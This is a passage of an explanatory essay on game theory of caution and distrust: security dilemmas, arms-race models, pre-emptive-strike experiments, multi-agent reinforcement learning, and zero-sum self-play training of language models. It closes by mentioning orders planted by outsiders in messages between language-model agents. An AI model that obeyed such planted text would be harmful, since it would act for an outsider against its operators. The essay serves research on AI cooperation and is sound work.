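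An optimin agreement can survive some temptation to cheat. In one of Ismail's games, each player has three actions, none of which guarantees more than 0. The only Nash equilibrium gives each player 5, while the optimin agreement gives each 100. Either player could gain another 5 by departing from the agreement, but the other would still get 100. Ismail's later paper, *Super-Nash Performance* (2025), shows that for every Nash equilibrium there is an optimin agreement that guarantees every player at least their equilibrium payoff, even if the others profitably depart from the agreement.

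The criterion can also explain why people cooperate in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Suppose both start with 2, and each time a player continues, that player gives up 1 and the other gains 3. The game lasts at most four turns.

| Game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops on turn 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second player stops on turn 2 | 1 | 5 |
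| First player stops on turn 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second player stops on turn 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 6 |

In standard theory, the players reason backwards from turn 4. The second player would stop then to get 7 instead of 6, so the first player should stop on turn 3 to get 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning applies to the earlier turns, so the first player should stop immediately, and both get 2.

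If both players agree to always continue, the second player could gain by stopping on turn 4 but not on turn 2, when it would get 5 instead of 6. The first player could not gain by stopping on any turn. The first player's worst case is therefore 3 and the second player's is 6, both better than the 2 each gets if the first player stops at once. If the game lasted only two turns, the first player's worst case from continuing would be 1, so the agreement would no longer be better for both.

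Ismail finds that optimin predicts cooperation in centipede games with at least four turns if the total payoff grows. If the total stays constant, optimin predicts that the first player stops at once, because one player can gain only at the other's expense. In experiments, people also cooperate most when the total grows and least when it is constant, although standard theory predicts an immediate stop in both cases.

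Repetition helps for a similar reason. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (Ismail, 2022) considers 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. Either player can gain by defecting in the last round, but the other has already earned 297 by then. If both had defected throughout, each would have earned only 100.

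Optimin's guarantees, unlike maximin's, depend on the agent knowing its partner's payoffs and being right that the partner won't act against its own interests. A hunter who keeps to a stag agreement with an optimin worst case of 4 will still get 0 if the partner hunts hare by mistake, prefers hare for a reason the hunter doesn't know about, or is willing to lose 1 to make the hunter lose 4.

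## Can mutual caution provoke conflict?

In the stag hunt, an agent that plays safe by hunting hare leaves its partner free to do the same. Other precautions hurt even a partner who is careful. Suppose both water plants draw from the same river, and either can fill a reserve tank early in the day, which leaves less water for the other:

| | Neighbour leaves its tank empty | Neighbour fills its tank |
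|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves its tank empty | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent fills its tank | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Filling the tank guarantees 2 and leaving it empty guarantees 0, so two agents that follow the maximin rule both fill their tanks and get 2 each. On Tuesday, the same rule cost the plants the gain from splitting the load, but each still had the 4 it could earn alone. At the river, each plant pushes the other below what both would have if they left each other in peace. Withdrawal loses possible gains, whereas a precaution that harms or threatens the partner can start a conflict. (Withdrawal can do this too if the partner has come to depend on the help, for example by closing its own treatment line.)

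### The fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the most dangerous precaution of this kind, which is to attack first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up attacking each other purely because of what each expects the other to fear. The argument needs four premises:

1. Each side prefers peace to war.
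2. If war is coming, each side would rather strike first.
3. Each side thinks there is some chance that the other will strike, perhaps by mistake.
4. Each side knows that the other reasons in the same way.

The third premise is hard to remove. Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that a warning system may mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, a system that makes this mistake less often will miss more real attacks. Each side must therefore fear an accident, then a strike by an opponent who fears an accident, then a strike by an opponent who fears that strike. Schelling called this compounding a "multiplier" effect.

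Pessimism means that less compounding is needed before a side strikes. Suppose a side that strikes loses 6 whatever the other does, while a side that waits loses 10 if the other strikes and nothing otherwise. A side that maximises its expected payoff waits unless it puts the chance of an attack above 60%. If its degree of pessimism, γ, is 0.5, it strikes once its best estimate of that chance exceeds 20%. If γ is above 0.6, it strikes even when its best estimate is zero.

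### The security dilemma

States can also alarm one another without any plan to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem, known as the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). There is no world government to enforce agreements, so each state has to protect itself. Even a state that trusts its neighbour's present leaders can't be sure of their successors. But many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in response. All of them can end up less secure even though none wanted to expand.

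Britain, for example, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid coasts and cut off colonies, so it threatened other trading nations whether or not Britain intended it to.

Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that comes close to maximin reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would waste money but otherwise be no worse off if both built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. It therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

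Leaders who don't understand the dilemma think arming is the safe choice when in doubt. They also assume others know the weapons are defensive, so they take any objection as a sign of bad intentions. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, suggested to the Senate that a nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience.

Some precautions avoid the problem. Bars on a house's windows, for example, alarm only burglars. Jervis argued that states can also protect themselves without alarming others when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking. In 1914 the continental armies believed that whoever moved first would gain a decisive advantage, so they rushed to attack. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, so each navy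 prepared to defend itself. Jervis writes that if the armies had known what trenches and machine guns could do, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of attacking.

A state's strong defence reassures others only if the state can't use it as cover for an attack. Jervis therefore thought it best for a state to be hard to hurt but still have much to lose if cooperation broke down.

### How a small doubt spreads

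Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, turned the fear of a few aggressors into a model. Two leaders decide at the same time whether to build new weapons:

| Leader's payoff | Other builds | Other doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | −c | μ − c |
| Doesn't build | −d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's cost of building, which the other leader doesn't know. The gain from being the only one with new weapons is μ, and the loss from being the only one without them is d. If a leader thinks that the other will build with probability q, building is better when

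c < μ(1 − q) + dq

A leader whose cost is below μ builds whatever the other does. Most leaders have higher costs and would rather that neither side built.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, work through the simplest case, where costs are spread evenly over a range. Let that range be 0 to 100, with μ = 5 and d = 120. Only 5% of leaders are aggressors who always build. But a 5% risk of meeting one is enough to make leaders with costs up to 10.75 build as well. The risk is then nearly 11%, which persuades leaders with slightly higher costs, and so on:

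5% → 11% → 17% → 25% → 34% → 44% → 55% → 69% → 84% → 100%

In the only equilibrium, everyone builds. The result is the same however rare the aggressors are, as long as there are some.

The spiral can stop if being caught without weapons does less harm. With d = 60, leaders whose costs are above 60 never build, and only 11% of leaders build in equilibrium. It can also stop if low costs are rare. If d is 120 again but the chance that a leader's cost is below c is (c/100)², then 0.25% of leaders are aggressors. There is then an equilibrium in which only 0.28% build, though there is also another in which everyone does.

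None of these leaders is pessimistic, since they all maximise their expected payoffs. Pessimism makes the milder case, with evenly spread costs and d = 60, much worse:

| Degree of pessimism γ of both leaders | Share of leaders who build |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 60% |

If only one leader had γ = 0.2 and still expected the other to build 11% of the time, that leader would build 21% of the time. The rate rises from 21% to 29% because each leader knows the other is cautious too.

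### Talking to a possible aggressor

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which negotiation works, even though every leader wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Both leaders first announce that they are a "hawk" or a "dove". Aggressors and others with very low costs pose as doves, and the peaceful majority truthfully call themselves doves. Leaders with somewhat higher costs than the aggressors call themselves hawks.

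Two hawks then refrain from building, because each knows the other isn't an aggressor. A hawk and a dove both build. Two doves refrain unless one is an impostor. The hawks get into more arms races this way, but they always know what the other side will do. Once the hawks have identified themselves, fear of the aggressors can no longer spread through them to the majority. If aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

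Peaceful leaders must accept a small risk for this to work, because a leader who claims to be a dove may be lying. A leader who follows the maximin rule still faces a worst case of −d after any conversation, so still builds.

Sometimes the other side is lying. In 1935 Britain signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of its own, and Hitler used such agreements to gain time to rearm. Jervis thought Britain's policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances, but that it helped to destroy Europe because Germany's aims were not limited. The British were aware of the security dilemma, which made them more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour.

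### When fear keeps the peace

Deterrence theorists think that wars start when an aggressor expects to get away with one, so they recommend toughness. On this view, an arms race may prevent a war by making it too dangerous to start. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their 2004 model can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that conflict comes from mutual distrust.

Whether mutual caution can provoke conflict depends partly on how much the players would lose in a clash. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) uses a bargaining model to show that aggressive actions are strategic complements when conflict would do the players little harm and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise they are strategic substitutes, and a player who expects aggression has more reason to back down.

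Suppose two states claim the same island. A state that advances gets 2 if the other holds back, and both lose 5 if both advance. A state that holds back gets 1 if the other does too, and 0 otherwise. Under the maximin rule, both states now hold back and share the island peacefully. Under the weighted formula, they do the same if each has a γ above one sixth, even if each is sure that the other won't advance.

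Deterrence theorists could reply that this peace lasts only while both sides are cautious. A bolder state that knows its rival will always hold back can advance safely and take the 2, leaving the rival with nothing.

### Ending a conflict

Pessimism can also prolong a conflict that has already begun. In a game that Eichberger and colleagues use to study peace processes, each of two sides chooses an effort between 0 and 1 at a cost of c per unit. If both make a full effort, there is peace, which is worth 1 to each. Otherwise each side gets a smaller benefit:

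benefit = ε × (own effort + other side's effort)²

With ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5, half-measures are not worth their cost. If both sides make half an effort, for example, each gets a benefit of 0.1 for a cost of 0.25. Each side therefore does best to make either a full effort or none:

| Side's own payoff | Other makes a full effort | Other makes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| No effort | 0.1 | 0 |

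Suppose each side expects the other to make a full effort but gives weight γ to the possibility that it makes none. Then

value of full effort = 0.5(1 − γ) − 0.4γ

value of no effort = 0.1(1 − γ)

The difference is 0.4(1 − 2γ), so full effort by both sides is an equilibrium only if γ is at most 0.5. Above that, both sides stop trying, even though each expects the other to do its part. Both sides making no effort is also an equilibrium at every γ, so low pessimism makes peace possible but doesn't ensure it.

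Ambiguity can help a peace process if the sides respond to it optimistically. When a side gives its best case more than half the weight, it makes a full effort even if it expects the other to make none. Eichberger and colleagues quote Garret FitzGerald, a former Irish prime minister, who believed that the Northern Ireland peace process could not have come so far without ambiguity about matters such as what the ceasefire meant.

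### Pre-emptive strikes in the laboratory

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes an experiment in which people attacked one another although neither could gain money by it. Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. The first to press lost 100 yen, but the other lost 1,000 and could no longer strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that almost half the participants pressed. When only one of the two had a working button, just one person in 26 used it. This suggests that most of the attackers acted out of fear rather than spite.

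Their fear was also justified. Nearly everyone who pressed did so within the first second. Against such a partner, a player with an even chance of being faster averages 950 yen by pressing at once and gets 500 by waiting. Against a partner who never presses, pressing yields 1,400 yen and waiting yields 1,500. Pressing is therefore better if more than about 18% of partners press, and far more than that did, mainly because they were afraid too.

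A smaller threat led to fewer attacks. When Mifune and colleagues gave 176 students 1,000 yen each and cut the damage from an attack to 500 yen, 19.3% attacked. By the same calculation, attacking would have paid only if more than a third of partners attacked. Fewer than that did, so the attackers were too fearful. The students were grouped by whether they preferred Klee or Kandinsky, and they were no more likely to attack someone from the other group than someone from their own.

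*War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017) reports that nationality mattered in a study of 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. The Chinese and Japanese students struck each other and the Americans more often than they struck their compatriots. Students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive were also more likely to strike. In a second study, American adults became less likely to strike Chinese partners after watching interviews that presented economic ties with China positively.

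Jing and colleagues then offered the students who had struck a different button, which cost both players the same small amount and prevented any attack. Most of them switched to it. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* describes a similar test:

| | Both players could strike | Only one player could strike |
|---|---|---|
| Struck when there was no protective button | 56.5% | 32.4% |
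| Struck when there was a protective button | 13.0% | 16.9% |
| Used the protective button | 46.4% | 11.3% |

When both players could strike, the protective button cut strikes by about three quarters. This supports Jervis's argument for defences that threaten nobody, though the button cost the partner a little. About a third of the participants in the second column struck someone who couldn't hurt them, which counts against a purely fear-based account.

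Experiments with groups also fit the fear account less well. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found that strikes were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected people to strike most often when facing a group of three. In the first of three experiments in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), a threat made members of groups more afraid but no more likely to strike. Students pressing a button in an experiment are also a poor guide to how a government would act in a crisis, or to how a language model would act when playing a government.

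### Distrust that confirms itself

When a precaution threatens other people, their reaction can seem to confirm the fear that prompted it. In 1970 the psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski reported on people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either cooperative or competitive aims. Cooperative players who met a competitor soon began to compete in self-defence. The competitors did not see that they had caused this, and tended to believe that nearly everyone was competitive. Cooperative players, who had seen both kinds of behaviour, expected some people to cooperate and others to compete.

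Withdrawal can preserve a false belief by preventing any test of it. People find out when they have trusted the wrong person, but usually not when they have refused to trust an honest one. Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the effect of this imbalance in a 2010 *Psychological Science* study. Their 120 participants each had €7.50, according to *The Trust Gap*, an article about the study. They watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money.

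On the whole, participants underestimated how trustworthy strangers were, even when they could earn money by guessing accurately. Some participants learned how a stranger would respond to trust only by trusting that stranger, as in ordinary life, and they remained cynical. Others learned this about every stranger, whether or not they had trusted them, and became less cynical. The cynicism therefore came at least partly from missing evidence.

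One defence of such distrust is that it is "better safe than sorry", as Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* puts it. A tendency to underestimate other people might have served humans well if misplaced trust did more harm than a missed opportunity. But missed opportunities add up when nothing corrects the estimate. Suppose the neighbouring plant would do its share six times in ten, and the agent puts the chance at three in ten. Even with no pessimism, the agent treats all the water itself every Tuesday. It loses 2 in expected payoff each week, and its own records never show the mistake. The agent could correct its estimate without risk if the neighbour's records showed how often the neighbour had capacity to spare.

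## Do agents trained to expect the worst cooperate badly?

The pessimistic agents described so far follow a rule their designers chose. An agent might also learn something like pessimism from its training, such as by playing millions of games against opponents that gained whenever it lost. If a water company then installs that agent at its plant, the agent may treat the neighbouring plant as an opponent too.

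Such training could leave the agent with a fixed way of playing safe, a belief that others are hostile, or a preference for beating others. In the stag hunt, any of the three would lead the agent to hunt hare. Hare guarantees 3, it is the best reply to a partner who will desert, and it never leaves the agent with less than its partner. Two further tests would tell them apart:

| What training left behind | After 1,000 rounds in which the partner always hunted stag | When the agent alone chooses between 4 for each player, and 3 for itself and 0 for the partner |
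|---|---|---|
| A fixed way of playing safe | Still hunts hare | Chooses 4 each |
| A belief that others are hostile | Hunts stag | Chooses 4 each |
| A preference for beating others | Still hunts hare | Chooses 3 and 0 |

The long record corrects a mistaken belief if the agent still learns from experience. When the agent chooses alone, it has no partner to fear, so it gives up 1 only if it values being 3 ahead.

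An agent may also cooperate badly because it never learned how. If it can't interpret a partner's hint, for example, it will make mistakes even when it trusts the partner and wants them both to do well.

### An assumption written into the algorithm

In some learning algorithms, the designers have written down what the agent should assume about others. Q-learning is a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts the estimate after every trial. Michael Littman adapted it to two-player zero-sum games in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). His version, minimax-Q, learns a value Q for every combination of the agent's action and the other player's. It then values a state as follows:

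V(state) = max over own policies of (min over the other player's actions of expected Q)

This is the security level, computed from learned values. Littman tested the method on a simplified football game played on a small grid. Opponents trained to beat ordinary Q-learners won every game against them, but opponents trained to beat minimax-Q lost more than a third of their games against it.

The formula contains no estimate of what the other player usually does. Once a minimax-Q agent has tried every combination of actions in the stag hunt often enough to learn the payoffs, it will value the game at 3 and hunt hare, even if its partner has hunted stag in 99% of the rounds.

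In 2001 Littman published friend-or-foe Q-learning, in which the designer labels each of the other players in advance. The agent uses the minimax-Q formula for a foe. For a friend, it assumes that the other player will choose whatever suits the agent best:

V(state) = max over own actions and the friend's actions of Q

The agent values the stag hunt at 4 and hunts stag when the label is "friend", but the same experience leads it to hunt hare when the label is "foe". A foe learner is guaranteed at least the value it computes, whoever the other player is, but a friend learner is not.

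The friend label doesn't always produce cooperation, either. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the agent's highest payoff is the 4 it gets by defecting while its partner cooperates. A friend learner defects because it expects its partner to cooperate anyway. A foe learner also defects, because defecting guarantees it at least 1.

### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a game in which caution fails although the players want exactly the same thing. Each cell gives the payoff that both receive:

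| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the players don't randomise, the maximin rule leads both to choose C, because A and B could each lose them 30. They get 5 each, although they could get 11 each and neither has any reason to deny it to the other.

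Ordinary learners do a little better. They usually start at C as well, but then the agent discovers that B scores 6 against a partner who chooses C. Once the agent has moved to B, the partner does best to follow, and both get 7. The game is named for this gradual climb. The players tend to stay at B because a player who tries A alone loses 30.

An ordinary learner attributes low payoffs to its own action when its partner's exploration caused them. While the partner is still trying every action equally often, A yields 11, −30 or 0, an average of −6.3, whereas C averages 1.7. The agent therefore abandons A before the partner can settle on it.

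Optimistic learners give less weight to disappointments. In hysteretic learning, which Laëtitia Matignon, Guillaume Laurent and Nadine Le Fort-Piat proposed in 2007, an agent raises its estimate quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. The table shows roughly where an agent's estimates settle when its partner chooses at random and it lowers them at a tenth of the speed it raises them.

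| Agent's action | Worst payoff | Average payoff | Hysteretic estimate | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −6.3 | 6.7 | 11 |
| B | −30 | −5.7 | 4.8 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5 |

The hysteretic agent and a partner that learns the same way both prefer A, so they get a reward of 11. Lenient learners, which Liviu Panait, Keith Sullivan and Sean Luke introduced in 2006, ignore most low rewards at first and fewer of them as training continues.

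This optimism is reasonable because the partner shares the agent's goal. A payoff of −30 shows that the partner hasn't yet learned what to do, and the shared goal gives it a reason to learn. The same optimism leads to mistakes when a good result was luck. Suppose that when both players choose B, they get 14 or 0 on the toss of a coin instead of a steady 7. An agent that remembers only the best result of each action would value B at 14 and choose it over A, earning 4 less on average. An offline learner without a penalty makes the same mistake when it trusts a lucky trial.

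### Pessimistic learning in a team

A hysteretic learner can wait for its partner to improve, but waiting doesn't help agents that learn from a fixed record, because the partner's recorded actions never change.

In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism* (2021), Pan, Huang and colleagues applied conservative Q-learning, a popular form of offline pessimism, to teams of agents. The method lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the training data and raises the value of common ones. In their test, each agent had to cover a different landmark without colliding with the others. As the team grew from one agent to five, the method's advantage over the policy that had produced the data shrank sharply. Adding agents did no harm when they gave each agent its own landmark, so that no coordination was necessary.

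Pan and colleagues traced the agents' poor cooperation to how they searched for better actions, rather than to their pessimism. Each agent improved its policy in small steps and got stuck wherever every small step looked worse. The researchers kept the pessimistic values but widened the search by having each agent also sample other actions and training its policy towards those with the highest values. The table gives the results for three agents and three landmarks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

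| Source of the data | Conservative Q-learning | Conservative Q-learning with a wider search | Staying close to recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 24.0 | 34.4 | 9.8 |
| All experience up to moderate skill | 20.0 | 37.9 | 15.4 |
| Moderately skilled policy | 34.1 | 47.9 | 29.3 |
| Expert policy | 98.2 | 114.9 | 108.3 |

The wider search helped with every dataset, so much of the team's trouble came from failing to find good actions that already had high pessimistic values. But every method compared is cautious in some way, so the scores don't measure how much pessimism itself reduces performance.

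Teams can also fail to coordinate without pessimism. Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, examine the common practice of training each agent to respond to its teammates' recorded actions. Suppose two water plants must run their pumps at the same pressure, and their loss is the square of the difference. In the logs, the first plant averages 3 bar and the second averages 5. Each plant's agent learns to match the other plant's recorded average, so the first runs at 5 and the second at 3, leaving them as far apart as before.

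In another game from Tilbury and colleagues, two agents each choose a number and share a reward equal to the product, so they do well if both numbers have the same sign. The agents were given the exact reward function and a record of numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. By chance, the first agent's recorded numbers averaged −0.02 and the second's averaged 0.04. From each of three starting points, these small averages pushed the first agent's number up and the second's down throughout training, towards ever lower rewards.

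More data doesn't necessarily help. In one of the more complicated games, agents that learn in this way can't find either of the two best outcomes from any record centred on zero, however large. A record that covers the best policy is enough to limit a single agent's loss. But as Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026) point out in *CODA*, a team can have such a record and still fail, because each agent is adapting to teammates who no longer act as they did in the record.

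Both groups therefore try to make the data resemble the team's current behaviour. Tilbury and colleagues train more often on recorded actions close to what the agents now do. Hedman and colleagues train a generative model on the recorded data and use it to produce artificial experience that follows the agents' current policies. This solved the simple coordination games and gave strong results on simulated robots whose joints are controlled by different agents, though the artificial experience is only an approximation.

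Some caution is especially useful in teams. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared a training method that can pick actions slightly outside the recorded range with one that stays inside it. Going slightly outside can help a single agent, but it severely lowered a team's performance, because even a small departure by one agent can disrupt the others.

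Lee and colleagues also describe a failure that could be mistaken for pessimism. A team first chooses between a safe state that always pays 7 and a risky one that can pay 8. Suppose the risky state pays 8 if both agents take the second of two actions, 1 if only one of them does and 0 if neither does. A simple learner values a team's choice by adding up a separate value for each agent. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum values the 8 at only 6.5, so the team chooses the safe 7. It does so because the learner can't represent two actions that are worth much more together than separately, not because it penalizes risk. A learner that combines the agents' values more flexibly finds the 8.

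### Staying close to a known policy

A team might not need explicit pessimism if its members stay close to a policy whose results are well recorded. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, study one-step games in which each player maximises

expected reward − (1/η) × (distance between own policy and a reference policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small η means a large penalty. Language-model developers use the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to its reference model.

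Chen and Zhang proved that players can learn an equilibrium of this penalised game from a fixed record without subtracting any margin for error. With n recorded rounds, the most that players could still gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whereas earlier pessimistic methods achieved 1/√n for games without the penalty. The record must cover what happens when one player departs from the reference policy while the others keep to it. Designers can check this because they know the reference policy, whereas earlier theory required coverage around an equilibrium that nobody knew yet.

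The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty gets lighter, because the limit on what players could gain contains the factor e^(ηm), where m is the number of players. For two players, this factor is about 7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 5.

With a heavy penalty, players stay fairly close to the reference policy. In the stag hunt with η = 2 and payoffs scaled so that the highest is 1, players whose reference policy hunts stag 90% of the time do so 93% of the time in the penalised equilibrium. When the reference policy hunts stag 10% of the time, they do so only about 2.5% of the time. Neither pair is pessimistic. The second pair rarely cooperates because it learned from hunters who rarely trusted each other.

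### When the partner makes mistakes

Zero-sum training could also produce poor partners by giving an agent little reason to learn how others behave. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistakes cannot push an equilibrium player below its security level. An agent can therefore train against copies of itself (self-play) and still do well against strangers.

In a shared task, a partner's mistakes lower both players' payoffs. Two agents that learned the climbing game together might both choose A and get 11 every time. If one of them then plays with a stranger who chooses B instead of A one time in ten, the average falls to 6.9. If the stranger chooses B more than about 27% of the time, the agent would do better to switch to C, but it would not have learned this from training with a reliable partner.

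Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and tested it in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play scored highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained alongside a model of human play did better with people. The self-play agents relied on their human partners to play like well-trained copies of themselves. They weren't too suspicious, and a little more caution would probably have helped.

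The board game Diplomacy allows a comparison between a zero-sum game and one that involves cooperation, under one set of rules. In the full game, seven players fight over a map of Europe, and since nobody can win quickly alone, they form alliances and break them. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents by self-play, without human data, in a version without conversation. Their agent played better than people in a zero-sum, two-player variant. In the full game, the same approach produced an agent whose strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games.

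Incompatible conventions can explain this without any distrust. Seven copies of an agent can settle on their own way of signalling and supporting an ally, and a newcomer who learned from people won't recognise it. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues published a remedy similar to Chen and Zhang's penalty, training an agent by self-play while keeping it close to a policy that imitated people. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of the agent finished first and third in the ratings. Meta's Cicero agent, which negotiated in English as well as making moves, was kept close to human play in a similar way.

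### Zero-sum training of language models

Researchers now use zero-sum games to train language models, mainly to improve their reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model play against itself at noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation game. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight reasoning benchmarks. The team also measured how often the trained models won other games, but left cooperative games to future work.

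In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write new games. Adding the three from *SPIRAL* gave them 29 families of games with 336 variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised the average to 64.9. The benchmarks cover mathematics, general knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects, and none involves a partner.

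The negotiation games are the most likely to teach a model to prefer beating others. In the *GAMESMITH* version, players exchange resources that they value differently, so a trade can benefit both. But the game rewards only winning, so the model gains nothing from such a trade unless it helps the model win. The buyer and seller of a house, by contrast, would usually value a deal that benefited them even if it didn't put them ahead of each other.

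The closest thing to a test of cooperation is in *MARSHAL* by Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025). They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players share one score. Each Hanabi player sees the other's cards but not its own, so they must give each other hints. The table shows how well differently trained models played Hanabi with copies of themselves, as a percentage of the best possible result.

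| Training games | Small Hanabi | Larger Hanabi, new to every model |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| Poker | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Noughts and crosses, and poker | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| All three | 54.3 | 36.8 |

Models trained on a single zero-sum game did almost as well as those trained on Hanabi itself, although the last three rows alone might suggest that competitive training harms cooperation. The reported gain of 22.9 points for training on all three games implies that the untrained model scored about 14 on the larger version. Training on either zero-sum game alone therefore roughly doubled the score. If zero-sum training made models distrustful, each game should have lowered it. It is unclear why training on both zero-sum games together did so much worse.

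The scores also depend on factors unrelated to cooperation. Even the model trained on noughts and crosses lost 9.6% of its small Hanabi games by writing responses that were too long. When Yuan and colleagues trained it without a penalty for long responses, it lost 20.4% of games this way and its score fell from 50.5 to 38.2.

They then placed the models in AutoGen, a system in which several copies of a model work together on questions with known answers. The average score was 79.1 for the untrained model, 80.3 after training on the two zero-sum games and 82.2 after training on all three games. Zero-sum training did no visible harm here. More than half of the gap between the two trained models comes from one mathematics competition, where they differed by 6.7 percentage points, or two questions out of 30.

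Both tests measure how well a model works with a copy that wants the same result. The model never has to decide whether to rely on a partner who might do better by letting it down, and it can't outscore its partner because they share a score. A model could therefore play Hanabi well and still refuse to split the load with the neighbouring plant.

### The missing experiment

The hypothesis that zero-sum training makes a language model less willing to cooperate is plausible, since training on narrow tasks can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. But no direct test of it is widely known, and the results from *MARSHAL* give it little support.

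Comparing existing models wouldn't settle whether agents trained to expect the worst cooperate badly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different companies play competitive games similarly, and close to the play recommended in theory, but that their rates of cooperation differ by a factor of up to 48. The models differ in so many other respects that nobody could attribute this gap to zero-sum training.

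*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less in economic games than models that answer directly. Zero-sum self-play also trains models to reason, so a fall in cooperation afterwards might come entirely from the reasoning training and not from playing against opponents.

A good experiment would start with identical copies of one model and train them differently:

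1. One copy plays zero-sum games against itself.
2. Another plays the same games, but both players receive their joint score.
3. A third spends the same amount of computing on mathematics problems, which train reasoning without any other player.
4. A fourth gets no further training.

The researchers would repeat each kind of training several times, since a single run may give an unusual result. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) is a convenient starting point because it has language models play under cooperative, partly competitive and zero-sum objectives. Self-play improved the models' scores under the cooperative and partly competitive objectives. The researchers would still need to train a model under the zero-sum objective and then test it under the other two.

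The stag hunt would be a better final test than the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cares only about its own payoff defects however much it trusts its partner, so a model might cooperate less merely because it reasons better. Better reasoning gives a model no reason to abandon a partner it expects to stay in a stag hunt. If the copy trained on zero-sum games hunts hare more often than the copy trained on mathematics, training against opponents is therefore a more likely explanation than better reasoning.

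The researchers could then show the model a long record of a reliable partner, and let it alone choose between an outcome where both get 4 and one where it gets 3 and the partner gets 0. The water company's response would depend on the results. If the model has a false belief about the neighbour, access to the neighbour's records might be enough to correct it. If the model has a fixed habit, it would need further training with reliable and unreliable partners. If it has learned to value being ahead, better information about the neighbour could make things worse, because the model would know exactly when it could take advantage.

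## What do language-model agents lose when they distrust one another?

A water company can also make its agent distrustful by telling it to be. Operators of language-model agents usually write standing instructions for them and can easily add a warning about suspicious messages. They have good reason to, because a language model receives both its orders and its information as text. A message from the neighbouring plant's agent might contain a pressure reading, an honest mistake or an order planted by an outsider, and all three look alike.

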